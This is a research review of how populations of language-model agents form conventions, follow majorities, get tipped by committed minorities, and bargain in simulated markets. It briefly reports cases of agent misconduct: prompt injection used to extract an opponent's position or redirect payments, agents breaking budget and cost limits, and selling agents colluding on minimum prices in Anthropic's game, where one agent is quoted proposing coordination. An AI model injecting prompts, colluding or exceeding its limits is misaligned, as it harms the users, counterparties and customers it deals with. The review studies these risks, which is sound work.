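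The same calculation helps to explain why the threshold varies so much. If the lean is half as strong, the population has to be four times as large for the lean to outweigh luck. Llama populations choosing between "short" and "tall" always ended on the same word, even with only two agents, while Qwen populations choosing between "Black" and "White" remained unpredictable up to about 10,000 agents. The figure of 10,000 is less certain than the figure of two, because small errors in the table of probabilities matter when the lean is so slight, and 1,000 live answers per record were too few to reliably reveal an error of less than about three percentage points.

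To find out what happens in an infinitely large population, Flint and colleagues replaced the individual agents with shares. Let x_k be the share of agents whose record is k, and let P_k(i, j) be the chance that an agent with record i has record k after meeting an agent with record j. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The first term covers agents that lose record k when they play again, and the double sum covers those that gain it. Because the equation has no randomness and every population starts with empty records, the shares always follow the same path to the same outcome.

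The equation also shows whether an agreement is stable, meaning that the population returns to it after a few agents stray. For some combinations of model and word pair, only agreement on the strong word is stable. But according to the table in the earlier version's supplement, both agreements are stable for GPT-4o and Phi-4 on all eleven pairs. In those cases, populations settle on the strong word because they start with empty records, which lie on its side of the boundary between the two agreements. A large GPT-4o population that already used the weak word would probably keep it, so the certainty applies only to populations that start from scratch.

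For Llama, by contrast, at least one of the two agreements is unstable in nine of the eleven pairs. This fits the Llama 3.1 population's move from Q to M in the 2025 study. Size can also prevent agreement, even in the naming game. For {less, more}, neither agreement is stable, so a large population drifts away from agreement on either word and remains mixed. Convergence on {old, young} also becomes rarer as Llama populations grow.

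### When every agent reads the whole group

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave their agents no payoffs and no memory. The agents started evenly split between two arbitrary opinions, named k and z. At each step, software picked one agent, showed it a list of all the other agents and their current opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The prompt called the others "your friends" but didn't tell the agent to agree with them. The software also swapped the two names at random so that a mild bias toward one letter couldn't decide the outcome.

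The first experiments used groups of 50 agents, and each agent updated its opinion about ten times. In all 20 runs, groups of Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo agents became unanimous. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo groups never did. Llama 3 70B groups moved towards agreement, but the runs ended before they reached it.

To explain the difference, the researchers measured how an agent's choice depends on the state of the group. Let m be the number of agents with the first opinion minus the number with the second, divided by N. It is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 or −1 when it is unanimous. The chance that an agent picks the first opinion is then approximately

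P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β is the majority force, which measures how strongly an agent follows the opinion most others hold. Suppose 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, so that m is 0.2. An agent picks that opinion 50 per cent of the time if β is 0, 60 per cent if β is 1, 69 per cent if it is 2 and 88 per cent if it is 5.

Physicists use the same formula for a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of all the others. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that every model they tested follows this formula, but the 2025 preprint lists GPT-3.5 Turbo as an exception because it sometimes went against small majorities.

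A majority can sustain itself only when β is above 1. If the average of the agents' current choices is m and they all chose again from the same list, the new average would be tanh(βm), which is close to βm when m is small. A lead of 0.10 would shrink to about 0.08 if β were 0.8, but grow to about 0.15 if β were 1.5. When β is below 1, early leads die out and the group stays close to an even split.

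Above 1, a lead grows, but it need not reach unanimity. Even an agent whose list is unanimous picks the other opinion with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)). The group therefore settles at a level where a few agents are always straying and returning. It becomes unanimous only when chance brings all of them back at once. De Marzo and colleagues compared the usual distance from unanimity, which is about 2e^(−2β), with the usual size of the random swings, which is roughly e^(−β)/√N. The two are about equal when

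β ≈ (ln N)/2

At that value, an agent strays from a unanimous list with probability 1/(1 + N), so there is about one stray reply each time the whole group updates.

The threshold for β is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. If β is 1.96, a group of 50 has about one dissenter on average and often none, so it soon becomes unanimous. A group of 1,000 with the same β typically has more than 20 dissenters. The expected wait until all agents happen to agree grows exponentially with group size.

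A constant β would thus limit unanimity to groups of up to about e^(2β) agents, or 55 when β is 2 and 403 when β is 3. For most of the models, β also fell as the list grew longer, which lowers the limit further. The critical size is the number of agents at which the falling β meets the rising threshold.

AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release about the work, gives the reference for the peer-reviewed version, *AI agents can coordinate via majority following beyond human scale*, which appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. ScienceAlert reports these estimates from it:

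| Model | Date of version | Estimated critical size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | about 1,000, possibly more |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | not reached at 1,000 |

The estimate for GPT-4 Turbo is shaky because, in the preprint, the time that 1,000 agents took to agree comes from a single run.

Groups that pass the critical size also lose less agreement than the term suggests, and they lose unanimity first. The threshold for 30 agents is β = 1.7, and at that value the formula predicts that about 96 per cent of a large group will share the same opinion. In one demonstration, 150 Llama 3 agents broke up into ever smaller groups, partly because the simulation software split any group that was not unanimous when time ran out and restarted the parts separately.

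The researchers compare the critical size with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain informal groups of up to about 200. The comparison seems weak, since Dunbar's number concerns relationships that people keep up over time, while these agents only read a list. The researchers also find that the critical size rises exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. However, the fit uses only a handful of models and leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which they had only a lower bound.

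### Is the limit in following or in counting?

De Marzo and colleagues concluded that agents' tendency to follow the majority weakens in larger groups because of the social framing of the prompt, rather than an inability to count. They tested counting by asking the models for the more frequent letter in a sequence of two letters. When the two were nearly balanced, GPT-4o was right 82.5 per cent of the time in sequences of 51 letters and 76 per cent in sequences of 501. GPT-3.5 Turbo did about as well, with 84 and 80 per cent, although it couldn't follow a majority even in groups of 20.

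*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) disagrees and argues that the limit lies in getting from the list to the count. In one of its controls, the prompt asked only which opinion was more common, and GPT-4o's β stayed flat as the list grew. But this result agrees with De Marzo's own control. Both suggest that GPT-4o can find the majority in a long list about as well as in a short one when the prompt asks for it. Neither explains why its answers follow the majority less closely when the prompt asks which opinion to support. GPT-4o may not count the opinions unless told to.

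*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* also defines critical size differently, as the group size at which β falls to 1. Under this definition, a group has reached consensus when a clear majority can sustain itself, and a model whose β stays above 1 has no critical size. A model can therefore have a critical size under De Marzo's definition but not under this one.

Under either definition, the critical sizes in the table may not hold for models released since 2024. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) found that the same curve, with a term added for a model's own bias, fits almost all the tested combinations of nine models and 100 opinion pairs. But β differs from model to model, so researchers would have to measure each newer model's critical size separately.

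### Why the two results are compatible

Both teams used GPT-4o. In the naming game, GPT-4o populations reached consensus at every size tested, but De Marzo estimates that GPT-4o groups stop becoming unanimous at around 80 agents. A difference between models therefore can't fully explain the different results.

The naming game and De Marzo's experiment differ most clearly in what an agent's prompt contains. In the naming game, the prompt contains at most five encounters, whether the population has six members or a million, so the same table of probabilities describes an agent at every size. In De Marzo's experiment, the prompt contains the opinions of the other N − 1 agents, so adding agents changes the prompt and, for most of the models tested, weakens the response to the majority.

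The teams also measured different outcomes. Flint and colleagues measured which word won, and in large populations the models' own leanings determined the winner. De Marzo and colleagues removed such leanings by swapping the names, then measured whether every agent agreed. The naming-game researchers counted a population as converged when 98 per cent of recent encounters were matches. A population of 1,000 in which ten agents used the other word could meet that standard, because about 98 per cent of random encounters would still match, but it would not meet De Marzo's requirement that every agent agree.

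In both designs, chance matters less in larger groups. In the naming game, the weak word can win only by chance, so the outcome is more certain in a larger group. In De Marzo's groups, once β is below the threshold, the last dissenters can join the majority only by chance, so a larger group is less likely to become unanimous. Llama's trouble with {less, more} is similar, because the agents' average behaviour leads away from both agreements and small populations can reach one only by chance.

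It is unclear how much of the conflict comes from the information alone, because the naming game also gave agents a memory and rewarded them for matching. A direct test would keep both features and add a list of everyone's latest choice to the prompt. If GPT-4o populations then stopped converging at around 100 agents, the list would be the cause.

### How far the findings extend

Both teams filled each population with copies of a single model, so we can't infer from their results what a mixed population would do. For example, we can't tell whether the agents would settle on "her" or "his" if half ran on Qwen and half on Llama.

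Both studies also allowed only two options. Flint and colleagues needed this limit for practical reasons, since five encounters allow 1,365 different records with two words but about 10 billion with ten. They also tested a variant in which agents gave each other short reasons for their choices. Collective bias again appeared in neutral agents and grew with population size, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversal also occurs in this variant.

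De Marzo's agents had nothing at stake. He told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that goals or rewards would probably make coordination easier. That seems plausible if agents are rewarded for agreeing, as in the naming game, but less so if their goals conflict.

Finally, neither team placed its agents in a social network. Any agent in the naming game could meet any other, and De Marzo's agents could see everyone. Passaro and colleagues found that restricting who meets whom can occasionally change which word wins. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) studied networks where agents had competing incentives and saw only their neighbours' choices. ChatGPT agents on one network followed the local majority closely, but the whole group reached consensus in only 18 of 30 runs. Different clusters can each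 keep their own choice, as on Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's networks. Letting agents exchange private messages made consensus across the whole group less likely.

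## When does a group override its members, and can a minority turn it?

An established convention restrains the agents that follow it, because an agent that switches alone stops matching its partners. A committed minority, a group of agents that always use the same alternative whatever the others do, can overturn the convention if it is large enough. The smallest share of the population that can do this is called the critical mass. In the 2025 naming game, the critical mass ranged from one agent in 48 to two thirds of the population.

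### The human benchmark

Groups of agents are usually compared with groups of people. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online for *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Each group played a game for money in which random pairs typed a name for a picture of a face. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers added confederates who always typed a different one.

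The researchers counted the convention as overturned when more than half of the members outside the minority had adopted the new name. All five groups with a minority of 25 per cent or more switched. The other five, with minorities of up to 21 per cent, kept the old name, and on average only 6 per cent of their members outside the minority were using the new one at the end. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

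Earlier estimates ranged from 10 to 40 per cent. The lowest came from simulations of linguistic conventions and the higher ones from studies of gender conventions, for example in corporate leadership. Centola and colleagues don't expect their own figure of 25 per cent to be universal.

The threshold can be well below half because committed agents influence others and nobody influences them. Suppose a share C of a large population always plays a new letter, and a share x of the rest currently plays it too. The chance that an agent's next partner plays the new letter is

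p = C + (1 − C)x

If the other agents go with the majority of their last five partners, the naming game's majority formula given earlier converts p into the next value of x. When C is 15 per cent, x settles at about 6 per cent and the old letter survives. When C is 20 per cent, x keeps growing until nearly everyone has switched. The threshold is about 17 per cent, but it rises to 24 per cent if agents remember 11 partners, because a minority is less likely to dominate a longer record by chance. The people in the experiment behaved as if they remembered 9 to 13 encounters, so this rule explains the human result quite well.

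### Overturning a letter

Flint Ashery and colleagues created a convention by giving every agent a record that contained only matches on one letter. They then had some agents play the other letter in every encounter. They counted the convention as overturned once 95 per cent of the last 3N encounters were matches, where N is the number of agents (so 72 encounters for a population of 24). With three of the four models, this had to happen within 30 rounds.

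| Model | Agents | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The letter M won more often when populations started with empty records. It was also harder to overturn in every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which the evidence of a collective bias was already weak.

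The two extremes are less certain than this pattern. Llama-2-70b-Chat was the slowest model to form conventions, so fewer than 16 committed agents might have succeeded given more than 30 rounds. The 2 per cent figure comes from only three runs, with agents that remembered three encounters instead of five. The 95 per cent test also can't detect a flip caused by a single agent, because that agent takes part in only one encounter in 24. If the other 47 had all kept playing Q, 95.8 per cent of encounters would still have been matches. The researchers also tracked how often the agents produced the minority's letter, which is better evidence.

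### Why some conventions hold better than others

Llama 3.1 populations abandon the convention Q on their own, while other conventions hold. To explain this, Flint Ashery and colleagues compare a convention to a basin. The basin is wide if the population ends up there from many starting records, and deep if the population returns after some agents stray.

Among Llama 3.1 agents, Q has almost no stability as a convention. An agent occasionally plays M, which puts an M in its partner's record. Agents with mixed records tend to favour M, so it spreads. M is much more stable. Llama 3.1 agents also strayed from M, even when undisturbed, but their responses brought them back to it, and overturning it took ten committed agents out of 24.

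Llama 3 agents never strayed from M once they had settled on it, yet six committed agents out of 48 were enough to overturn it. The shorter memory may explain part of this. Still, a population's stability when left alone seems to be a poor predictor of how well it will resist a committed minority.

How well a convention resists a committed minority also depends on which alternative the minority promotes. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) calculated the critical mass for every pair among eight conventions in very large populations. With a DeepSeek model, committed agents needed to make up only 3 per cent of the population to move it from one convention to another, but more than 63 per cent to move it back. For another pair, the figures were 21 and 29 per cent. With a small Llama model, some pairs had no stable convention. A single figure for how robust a convention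 is would therefore be misleading.

The committed agents' position in the network also matters. Passaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents on networks where a few agents, the hubs, had far more contacts than the rest. The median critical mass was 3 per cent when the committed agents were the hubs, 16 per cent when they were placed at random, and 35 per cent when they had the fewest contacts. For most models, these networks were also easier to tip than populations in which any agent could meet any other.

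### When the majority outweighs an agent's own leaning

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo and colleagues studied groups whose agents get no reward for matching one another. As in the team's earlier experiments, each agent saw only a list of the others' opinions and chose which of two positions to support. The groups usually had 50 agents. The researchers tested nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, on 100 pairs of opinions covering topics from gun control to cats and dogs.

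To separate the majority's pull from an agent's own leaning, they fitted the same S-shaped curve as before to each model's choices. The curve's steepness again gives the majority force, β, and its sideways shift gives the leaning, h. If h is 0.2, an agent is undecided when the opposing view leads by 20 percentage points (60 to 40), rather than when the list is evenly split.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. An agent that sees an even split then has a 69 per cent chance of picking the view it leans towards, so a large group that starts evenly split will settle on that view. But if more than about 72 per cent of the agents start with the opposing view, the group settles with about 94 per cent of its members holding that opposing view, even though each would probably reject it if the others were evenly divided.

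A group can get stuck like this only if β is above 1 and the leaning is weaker than

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of the tanh function. The limit is 0.27 when β is 2 and 0.43 when β is 3. The more closely agents follow the majority, the stronger the leanings that the group can override.

The simulations matched this theory. When groups of Gemma 3 27B agents started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they consistently settled on the first. When 70 per cent started with the second, some runs ended on each position, and when 90 per cent did, nearly all runs stayed with the second. On renewable energy and fossil fuels, the same model always returned to renewable energy. More than 60 per cent of Gemma 3 27B's opinion pairs were within the limit, compared with about 60 per cent for Gemini and 30 per cent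 for GPT-5 mini.

De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck state collective misalignment. By their definition, a group is misaligned when it is stuck on a different view from the one it would reach from an even split, so a group that leans towards cats but is stuck on dogs would count. The stuck view need not conflict with human values. The researchers write that each agent remains aligned when queried in isolation, but they estimated the leanings from agents that were reading a list of other opinions, and an agent with no list might answer differently.

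The result does not seem to depend on the groups being small. In tests of three models with up to 500 agents, β stayed about the same or rose slightly, while leanings tended to weaken. In the same team's earlier work, by contrast, β fell in larger groups for most models. The curve kept its shape across five wordings of the prompt, but a group could get stuck on a given pair under one wording and not under another.

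### After the pressure stops

To test whether groups return to their original view, De Marzo and colleagues added agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them. When they added 35 supporters of biological sex classification to 50 Gemma agents, the group adopted that view and kept it after the supporters were removed. On energy, they added 225 supporters of non-renewable sources, but the group returned to favouring renewable energy once those supporters were removed. Adding enough of these agents can shift either group, but the new view lasts only if the group can sustain it without them.

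A system shows hysteresis when its state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. The researchers tested for this by raising and lowering the number of stubborn agents in small steps, and the group switched at different numbers on the way up and on the way down. However, they seem to have allowed only about one update per agent before measuring each step, so part of the difference could be because the group had not finished responding. The groups that kept the new behaviour after the stubborn agents had left are better evidence of lasting change.

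De Marzo and colleagues divide the number of stubborn agents by the number of ordinary ones, which gives 35/50, or 70 per cent. To compare this with the naming game results, we need the stubborn agents' share of the whole group, which is 35/85, or 41 per cent. The researchers also report that for some opinion pairs fewer than 10 per cent were enough.

### Capture and reform

Committed agents can impose a harmful convention on a group or remove one, but the share of agents needed can be very different. In the example where β is 2 and h is 0.2, De Marzo's equations imply that committed agents must make up about 28 per cent of a large group to push it from the view it leans towards to the opposing one, but only about 4 per cent to bring it back. A group that has been pushed away from the view it leans towards may therefore be easy to bring back, although it is unlikely to return on its own.

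Reform is much harder when the agents themselves lean towards the harmful option. If the leaning is above the limit, a temporary campaign has no lasting effect, as with the 225 supporters of non-renewable energy. Developers would have to change the model or the prompt, or keep the committed agents in place permanently.

An attacker may not need many committed agents, since agents respond to the opinions they see. De Marzo and colleagues point out that a small group could look like a majority by posting more than everyone else, and that someone could show an agent an invented list of peers. Limiting the number of hostile agents would not prevent either tactic.

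A third convention can also help an attacker or a reformer. In one example from *Indirect tipping*, committed agents had to make up 17 per cent of the population to change the convention directly. They needed 14 per cent when they first briefly promoted another convention, which unsettled the old one, and then switched to their real target. But fewer than 10 per cent of the routes through one intermediate convention needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct route.

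Timing is a particular risk for reformers. Flint and colleagues found that committed agents could often stop early and let the population finish the change. But in 3 to 13 per cent of cases, stopping too soon allowed a third convention, which nobody had promoted, to take over.

### From letters to norms with stakes

We can't tell from these thresholds how many committed agents it would take to change a norm that matters to those who follow it. In the letter games, both conventions bring the same reward, so an agent loses nothing by switching once its partners have. Words such as "gay" and "straight" have social meaning, but the agents in Passaro's simulations still got the same reward for matching on either.

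Even a simple difference in payoffs can change the threshold greatly. Suppose that a match on the old letter still earns 100 points and a failure costs 50, but a match on the new letter earns V. An agent that expects its next partner to play the new letter with probability p does better by switching when

p > 150/(V + 200)

If V is 100, more than half of an agent's recent partners must have played the new letter. With a record of five encounters, this gives the critical mass of 17 per cent calculated above. If V is 40, four of the last five partners must have played it, and the critical mass rises to about 40 per cent. If V is 200, two are enough, and the critical mass falls to about 3 per cent.

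These payoffs leave out the blame or punishment that people may face for breaking a norm. Reformers may also give up, whereas the committed agents in the experiments never quit, however many points they lose. Attachment to the old convention does not necessarily raise the threshold much, though. When Centola and colleagues added a bias towards the established name to their model of human behaviour, the predicted critical mass rose only slightly.

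Agents may also respond to each other differently when the task changes. If they average their neighbours' opinions and have no lasting attachment to their own, a minority can sway them without reaching a critical mass. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) applies to such agents the classic result that a single stubborn member eventually leads everyone connected to it to adopt its opinion. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), even the smallest biased minority tested shifted the opinions of neutral agents, and larger minorities shifted them further.

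Pressure can also backfire. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight fairly small models revised their confidence in a claim after reading a peer's view, and found that they sometimes moved away from that view. In his simulations of 10,000 such agents, the network's connectivity explained almost none of the outcome, so even Passaro's finding about hubs may not carry over to debates about facts.

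Tipping points may still be predictable for norms with stakes. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites controlled experiments by Andreoni and colleagues in which measurable features of a population predicted its tipping point. To make such predictions for language-model agents, researchers would first have to measure how the agents respond when they lose something by switching and when others can punish them for switching.

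## What happens when agents bargain over conflicting interests?

Unlike the agents in the naming game, a buyer and a seller have a reason to hold out for a better price. Both may gain from a sale, but whatever the buyer saves on the price, the seller loses. Researchers have run many thousands of such negotiations between language-model agents, most of them in ordinary language. The agents often reach a deal, but it may be a poor one for one of the people they represent. When selling agents make deals with each other, their customers can lose more than the sellers gain.

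### One sale, many possible deals

Suppose a seller will accept 60 or more for a bicycle and a buyer will pay up to 100. These limits are their reservation values, the worst price each would accept. Any price between 60 and 100 leaves both at least as well off as no deal. The sale creates a surplus of 40, and the price determines how they share it.

| Outcome | Seller gains | Buyer gains | Total |
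|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at 62 | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Sale at 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Sale at 98 | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| No sale | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three sales are efficient, in the sense that no other price would help one side without hurting the other. But a seller who gets 62 receives only 5 per cent of the surplus. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines the two shares as

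seller's share = (p − s)/(b − s), buyer's share = (b − p)/(b − s)

where p is the price, s the seller's limit and b the buyer's. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) measures a seller's advantage from the equal split, which here is a price of 80. This is also the price that maximises the product of the two gains, (p − 60)(100 − p), a standard solution in bargaining theory.

In practice, neither side knows the other's limit, so both may ask for too much and waste time. If each extra round destroys a tenth of the remaining surplus, a deal in the third round leaves 40 × 0.9² = 32.4 to share. The agents also can't be sure a deal is possible. If the buyer's limit were 50, no price would suit both, and they should walk away. A high deal rate is therefore a good sign only when there is a range of prices both sides could accept.

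The surplus can also grow when the parties bargain over several issues. A tenant who plans to stay for years loses little by signing a long lease, and a landlord who dislikes looking for tenants may cut the rent in return. Negotiation researchers call this integrative bargaining, and call bargaining over price alone distributive.

### How often agents agree

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents running on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conducted 9,840 supply-chain negotiations. They agreed in 98.9 per cent of them and, leaving aside the cost of delay, captured 95.4 per cent of the largest possible surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, where each side learns what it can from every offer and responds optimally. The delay cost 21 to 34 per cent of the largest possible surplus, depending on how patient the parties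 were. The agents took even longer when delay cost nothing, so they did respond to the cost, but not enough.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which agreement was less certain. The organisers recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and each negotiated with every other over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer, in about 120,000 negotiations in total. The agent with the best all-round results reached agreement in 81 per cent of its negotiations. This was among the highest rates, so most of the others must have failed to agree in about a fifth of theirs or more. The organisers had told the agents explicitly that they could walk away, which may explain part of the difference from the supply-chain study.

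Vaccaro and colleagues had another model score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests). Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals, and in the tenancy and job negotiations they earned more points overall. But they got less out of the deals they reached than colder agents did. Dominant agents got more out of their deals but created less value together with their counterparts.

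The finding that warm agents get worse terms is hard to interpret because warm and cold agents don't complete the same deals. Suppose a warm seller in the bicycle example sells one bicycle for 80 and another, to a difficult buyer, for 62. A cold seller also gets 80 for the first but loses the second sale. The warm seller averages a gain of 11 per deal and the cold one 20, although the warm seller does at least as well with each buyer. People who wrote warm instructions may also have differed from the others in ways that the two scores don't capture.

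The agent that claimed the most value for itself partly cheated, using a technique called prompt injection. Its messages contained commands that made the opposing model reveal its position, and it then applied pressure whenever that model offered less than it had revealed. The opposing agents rated their experience with it among the worst 4 per cent. The best all-round agent instead worked through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before making an offer. Its instructions also included safeguards to stop opponents from extracting this plan. It ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and the 93rd for value claimed.

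### What a weaker model costs

All the competitors in that tournament used the same model. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead paired nine models with one another as buyers and sellers of cars, electronics and houses. Both sides received the retail price. Only the seller received the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer received the budget. Each pair negotiated prices for 50 products at five budget levels, with up to 30 rounds per negotiation.

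To estimate the cost of using a weaker model, the study compared pairings of models in 39 cases where every pairing reached a deal. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong model, and GPT-3.5 and two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were the weak ones. A DeepSeek-R1 buyer got 6.1 per cent off the retail price when the seller also used DeepSeek-R1, and 17.4 per cent off when the seller used GPT-3.5. Weak sellers received 9.5 per cent less on average than a strong seller would have, while weak buyers paid 1 to 2 per cent more than a strong buyer.

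The 9.5 per cent is a fall in price, so sellers' profits fall by a larger percentage. A seller with costs of 80 whose price falls from 100 to 90.5 loses nearly half of its profit. However, these figures are averages of dollar amounts, and the average payment was about 1.4 million dollars, so the results mostly reflect the most expensive items.

Some agents also broke their instructions. The smaller Qwen model went over budget in 11.8 per cent of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9 per cent as a seller. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 6.3 and 5.8 per cent. Newer and larger models broke these limits less often, but none of the nine always kept to them. At the lowest budget, 80 per cent of the wholesale cost, no price could satisfy both sides, so in any deal the buyer overspent, the seller sold at a loss, or both.

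Other agents wasted their users' money without breaking a limit. When given more than enough money, some buyers revealed their budget early, and the seller then raised its price above the retail price. Others kept haggling until the rounds ran out, even after the seller had named its final price. Buyers with small budgets got discounts nearly nine percentage points larger than buyers with generous ones, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to harder bargaining. But part of this gap probably arises simply because buyers with small budgets can only afford deals with large discounts.

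The deal rate was a poor guide to performance here. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Qwen model closed more deals than average at every budget level but made little profit on them. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices as both buyer and seller but closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1, the most profitable seller, balanced price with deal rate and made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5.

The weaker negotiator isn't always easy to identify. Within the Qwen family, larger models bargained better. But in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a model's developer was a more reliable predictor of which side would gain than its capability rank. Instructions mattered even more. The level of patience set in the prompt accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in how the two sides split the surplus, and the best level depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. A user with a capable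 model could therefore still do badly because of one line in the prompt.

### Do people notice?

The most direct evidence comes from a market with real goods. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each a budget of 100 dollars. Its model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy. Agents based on the interviews then posted offers and haggled on Slack, with no human involvement. In the run that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total, from more than 500 listed items. These figures don't give a deal rate in the earlier sense, because nobody knows how many of the unsold items had a willing buyer.

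Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable. People completed about two more deals when Opus represented them. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The same broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic notes that its estimates of these price differences may be too high if Opus agents also picked better opportunities.

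After the trading, participants saw their results from all four runs without knowing which model had produced them. Of the 28 people represented by Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale that ran from unfair to one side to unfair to the other, with 4 as the midpoint.

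Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the price gap. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. The fairness scores could also hide deals that were unfair in opposite directions. Still, these participants could compare four outcomes side by side, whereas an ordinary user would see only one and have even less chance of noticing that another agent could have done better.

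Participants also could not make up for a weaker model by telling it to be tough. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about 6 dollars more per item, but Anthropic found that nearly all of this came from their higher asking prices. A high asking price may be part of hard bargaining, so adjusting for it could remove a real effect. These results also conflict with an experiment cited in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), in which agents with instructions written by different people produced more varied outcomes than people bargaining with each other. The entrants in the negotiation competition had days to test and revise their prompts, whereas Anthropic's employees gave their instructions in an interview of less than ten minutes.

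People may also misjudge which kind of help benefits them. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), groups played negotiation games with an AI that could advise them, comment on their own proposals or negotiate for them. Of the participants, 44 per cent preferred the adviser and 19 per cent preferred the delegate. Yet the groups' total surplus rose significantly only when they could use the delegate. The AI was equally capable in each role, but it helped less as an adviser because people followed only some of its suggestions. Some participants may have valued control more than the extra gain, in which case their choice was not a mistake.

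### When a buyer could go elsewhere

Competition could protect someone whose agent negotiates poorly. If a second shop sells the bicycle for 70, the buyer has no reason to pay the first shop more than 70, even if the bicycle is worth 100 to her. An agent that compares offers therefore doesn't need much skill at haggling.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents compare offers. The simulated market at Microsoft had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses (restaurants or building contractors), each with its own agent. A customer's agent searched for businesses, messaged them, received proposals and paid for one. An order was worth nothing to the customer unless it included every requested item and amenity. If it did, it was worth twice the average price of the items, and the customer gained that value minus the price paid.

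The researchers report these gains rather than the share of customers who made a deal. When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the greatest possible total gain. As the list of search results grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few of the businesses, however many the search returned.

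In a separate test, agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would then gain more by replying fast than by lowering their prices. Taking the first proposal did no harm in this test if the proposals were equally good, but an agent that pays before the others arrive can't know whether they are better, and it gives up the bargaining power that competing offers would give it.

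Sellers could also cheat by hiding prompt injections in their business descriptions, which could redirect all of some models' payments to them. Smaller models were also misled by invented awards and reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this, but it and one other model always took the first proposal in some conditions, so a model that resists fraud evidently doesn't always compare offers carefully.

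### When sellers agree with each other

Comparing prices does little for buyers if the sellers have agreed to keep them high. In a game from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three to eight agents to maximise their own profits as competing sellers with the same wholesale cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

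The agreed minimum prices are clear evidence of collusion, but the matched prices are weaker evidence because honest competition can also produce them. In the textbook version of this game, sellers of identical goods undercut one another until they all charge roughly what the goods cost them. Matching therefore harms customers only if the shared price is above the competitive level. Anthropic doesn't report the price levels or how many times it ran the game.

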